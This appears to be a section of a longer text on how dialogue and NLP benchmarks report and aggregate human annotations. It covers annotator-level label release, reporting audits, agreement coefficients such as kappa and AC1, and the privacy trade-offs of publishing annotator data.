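Other researchers can compare the four kinds of answer key only if a benchmark's designers release enough data to build them. If the file for the dinner booking records only "leave the user off," nobody can tell that three workers would ask again. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail, each allowing more kinds of key than the last.

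| What the designers release | Answer keys others can build from it |
|---|---|
| The winning label for each item | Gold label |
| The share of annotators choosing each option | Also a soft label, or a set of answers above a cutoff |
| Each annotator's answers, under an anonymous identifier | Also a separate key for each person |
| The same, with annotators' backgrounds | Also a separate key for each group |

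The first level is the most common. To see what it leaves out, Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well individual annotators agreed with the majority in datasets that kept each annotator's answers. In a collection of 58,011 texts labeled for emotion, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority's labels for disgust. On sentiment, the average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. Measuring this small gap required the individual answers. The researchers urged dataset designers to release individual answers, as Xu and colleagues later did for preference data.

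According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a shortage of datasets with individual annotators' answers held back research on annotators' perspectives, but designers have since released more. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) uses 46 such datasets in English alone.

### What published papers disclose

The largest audit of annotation reporting covers language research in general. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched papers from the field's main conferences for 34 terms such as "human evaluation." They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper in full and fill in 26 categories for every annotation task described. This produced records of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

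To check the model, people coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand and resolved their disagreements. The model matched the resolved answers 79.9% of the time, while two human coders matched each other 79.2% of the time. That comparison favors the model, because resolved answers contain fewer errors than one person's. The model matched individual coders' answers 74.8% of the time. It is accurate enough for broad trends but not for judging a particular paper.

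Most papers said where the annotators came from (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they labeled (86.0%). Other details were much less common.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 20% | 40% |
| Annotator training | 13% | 21% |
| Number of annotators per item | 69% | 63% |
| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |
| A method for resolving disagreement | 23% | 24% |
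| Whether annotators received pay | 37% | 63% |
| A specific rate of pay | 18% | 32% |
| Annotators' age | 1% | 7% |
| Annotators' gender | 1% | 8% |

The rows on agreement and disagreement include tasks with only one annotator, where neither applies, so they overstate how often papers omit this information. Even so, reporting on disagreement has hardly improved, and fewer papers now give the number of annotators per item, which readers need to judge how far to trust a majority vote. Researchers kept the spread of answers as the final label in only 14 of the 2,667 tasks and took a majority vote in 336.

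Reporting of annotators' education appears to have improved more, from 22% to 47%, but some of that increase may be because the model was told to count education as reported whenever a paper used highly expert annotators, who became more common. Over the same period, the share of tasks that relied on crowdsourcing fell from 47% to 25%.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also gave each task a reporting score, the share of applicable details that the paper reported. Average scores rose steadily until 2021 and rose a little more in 2022, when the conferences introduced a checklist for responsible research. After that, scores improved more slowly. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist brought a large immediate improvement, though it may have formalized habits that were already spreading. The score weights every detail equally, so stating the number of items counts as much as explaining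 what happened to disputed answers.

Throughout the period, studies that used people to evaluate a model's output reported less than studies that built a dataset. They more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. This is a serious weakness because such ratings are often the main evidence that one system is better than another. The audit has no separate figures for dialogue, and its search terms favored papers that feature human annotation prominently, so the true reporting rates may be lower.

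A second audit, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps in 284 hand-coded papers from 2024 and 2025 on systems that write free-form text, including dialogue. About half included annotator guidelines. That is more than in the first audit, probably because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, whereas Kunilovskaya's team asked whether someone could repeat the work. Hardly any papers calculated in advance how many judgments they needed or reported the statistical uncertainty of their results.

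In an automated count, Mei and colleagues found that the share of relevant papers using human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, while the use of LLM judges appears to be growing. Researchers often check those judges against human ratings, so poorly documented ratings make the judges harder to trust.

Even researchers who study offensive language often don't report annotators' backgrounds, though these plausibly matter in that field. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, gave no demographic information about annotators. Forty-eight used a simple majority vote, and nine discarded items on which annotators disagreed.

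### How benchmarks score answers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences to examine their *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. Exact matching, in which a response must be identical to the stored answer, contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%. Human ratings contributed in 13.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between models was due to chance.

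The review doesn't show how many of these benchmarks contained disputed items. Exact matching is fine for arithmetic, but for subjective labels Bean and colleagues recommend scoring rules that reflect the variation between people instead of requiring an exact match or reducing the labels to a single value. They also want designers to describe the raters' demographics. Their review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

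### A shared protocol for judging replies

*Evaluation of Response Generation Models* (Mousavi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2022) provides a reusable protocol for evaluating dialogue responses, including the guidelines, interface and analysis code. It covers task design, recruitment, running the study and reporting. Annotators read a conversation and one candidate reply at a time, so that they don't just pick the best of several. They judge whether the reply is appropriate, refers to the context, shows that the speaker is listening, and is grammatically correct.

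Annotators can also answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. For appropriateness, the protocol defines this answer as meaning that a reply partly makes sense and partly doesn't, so annotators who are certain of that judgment still have to choose "I don't know."

The reporting checklist includes the exact questions, the qualification test, the number of votes per reply, the agreement measure, and annotators' demographics, workload, time and pay. In a trial, Mousavi and colleagues planned to pay £8 an hour, based on an estimated 35 minutes per batch. Batches took 45 minutes on average, so workers earned about £6.20 an hour. Readers can calculate this only because the paper reports both the payment and the actual time.

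The trial compared two small Italian language models, GePpeTto and iT5, each with and without a personal story the user had told earlier. Seven crowd workers judged each model's replies to 42 conversations. The paper gives the results both by majority vote and as a share of all votes.

| Replies judged appropriate | By majority vote | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| GePpeTto | 67% | 58% |
| GePpeTto with the story | 60% | 55% |
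| iT5 | 67% | 67% |
| iT5 with the story | 81% | 68% |

The story improved iT5 by 14 points under majority vote but by only one point when every vote was counted. The two models without the story tied under majority vote and were nine points apart under the full count. A majority vote can exaggerate small differences, because one vote out of seven can turn a rejected reply into an accepted one, and the 14-point gain amounts to six replies. These models are long out of date, but the same could happen with any system whose replies people disagree about.

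### Why one agreement coefficient is not enough

The same trial shows that kappa can be misleading. When workers judged whether iT5's replies were grammatical, only 7 of their 294 votes were negative. Any two workers therefore gave the same answer at least 95% of the time, yet kappa was 0.06, because chance alone produces about 95% agreement when nearly 98% of votes are positive. For GePpeTto, which made more mistakes, kappa on the same question was 0.64. A reader who saw only the two coefficients would think that workers could hardly judge iT5's grammar.

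James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, recommends choosing a measure to suit the data. One alternative for lopsided labels is *Gwet's AC1*, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two options, the estimate is

Pe = 2π(1 − π)

where π (pi) is the overall share of positive votes. For iT5's grammar this is about 0.05, and AC1 comes out at about 0.95.

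AC1 can mislead in the other direction, since two workers who approve every reply without reading it have an AC1 of 1. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of public comments about AI harms, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together. Kappa fell to 0.000 on some tasks because one annotator chose the most common answer every time. Readers can't tell from these three measures whether that annotator was right every time or had stopped paying attention.

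A coefficient also averages over items. Suppose ten workers answer 100 yes/no items, with "yes" and "no" equally common overall. In one benchmark, every item splits nine to one. In another, 64 items are unanimous and 36 split five to five. Pairs of workers agree 80% of the time in both, so kappa is 0.60 in both. A gold label would represent nine of the ten workers on every item in the first benchmark, but 36 items in the second have no majority.

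An agreement coefficient also cannot distinguish errors from differences of interpretation. *MEDAL* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for judging chatbots, reports, based on follow-up interviews with several annotators, that their few disagreements came from personal opinion.

Agreement also depends on what the designers did to get it. In *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025), a study of chatbots that bring up earlier conversations, annotators had to redo a day's work if agreement was below 0.6. The final kappa was 0.70. Some annotators may have corrected real mistakes, but others may have changed reasonable answers to avoid redoing the work again.

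James advises researchers to publish confidence intervals and to show how answers vary within items. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants in group conversations, follows part of this advice. It reports a kappa of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69) and an AC1 of 0.67 for agreement between its LLM judge and people. It states that the human check excluded four submissions and that 340 of the 472 scoring criteria received at least two independent labels. These figures show how much evidence supports the agreement estimates, but not which criteria people disputed.

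### What a sufficient report contains

A report that lets others test all four views needs the following:

- the instructions exactly as annotators saw them, including examples and practice questions
- how the designers recruited and screened annotators, how many they excluded, and what annotators earned per hour of actual work
- the number of annotators for each item
- every individual answer, with a random identifier that stays the same across items
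- agreement on each item, as well as overall
- the aggregation rule, including what happened to ties and discarded items
- systems' scores under at least two scoring rules

Most of this describes the whole benchmark and needs stating only once. The entry for the dinner booking could be as short as this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | The assistant asks, "Shall I add you to tonight's dinner booking?" The user replies, "I have an early start tomorrow." |
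| Question | What should the assistant do next? (Choose one.) |
| Leave the user off | Workers 01, 02, 04, 05, 07, 10 |
| Ask again | Workers 03, 06, 09 |
| Add the user | Worker 08 |
| Agreement | 18 of 45 pairs (40%) |
| Stored label | Leave the user off, by majority vote |
| Score with the gold label | System X 1.0, System Y 0.6 |
| Score if two workers make an answer acceptable | System X 1.0, System Y 0.9 |
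| Total variation (lower is better) | System X 0.40, System Y 0 |

A reader can use the identifiers to check whether workers 03, 06 and 09 also ask again on other items. If the designers collected response sets or reasons, they could add a line for each.

### Cost and privacy

Publishing answers that designers have already collected costs little. Calculating agreement for each item takes a few lines of code, and the instructions can go in an appendix. Reconstructing these details later is much more expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that coding 72 tasks by hand took about €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 per task, and they could recover only what the papers reported. Cost is a better reason not to hire more annotators or collect reasons for every answer.

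Privacy is a more serious concern. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels usually carries little risk if the identifiers are random and only loosely linked to institutions and times. This argument concerns medical annotators, who are usually professionals taking part with informed consent. Crowd workers may have less say in how others use their data, so designers should explicitly ask for their consent. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset about the similarity of faces, replaced workers' Mechanical Turk identifiers with random ones and obtained consent to publish their age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity.

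Random identifiers don't guarantee anonymity. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that researchers identified people in a set of movie ratings released by Netflix. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes the re-identification of participants in interviews that Anthropic had released, and warns that AI agents greatly reduce the time and skill such attacks require. Even general descriptions of a person's work can be enough to identify them.

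An interview reveals far more about a person than a choice among three ways to handle a dinner booking. For most dialogue benchmarks, the greater privacy risk comes from written reasons, which may mention a worker's job or family, and from detailed demographics. In a small group, age, gender and ethnicity together may identify one person. *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue systems, told its 12 annotators that it would publish their ratings but keep their identities anonymous. It also describes them as five women and seven men who are computer science researchers in Europe, so their colleagues could perhaps guess who took part.

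Designers can reduce these risks by publishing some data openly and restricting access to the rest. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* gives the example of NLSY, which restricts access to details that could help identify people. A dialogue benchmark could likewise publish answers with random identifiers and broad age bands, and share annotators' reasons or finer demographics only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards should not pressure researchers to collect sensitive details when this is unnecessary or unsafe.

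Stronger anonymity can also prevent annotators from withdrawing their answers. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowdsourced data, includes an example in which the designers kept no link between people and their answers, and told annotators beforehand that they therefore couldn't withdraw answers later. A designer could instead keep the link privately for a few months, tell annotators the deadline for withdrawing, and delete the link before publishing the data.
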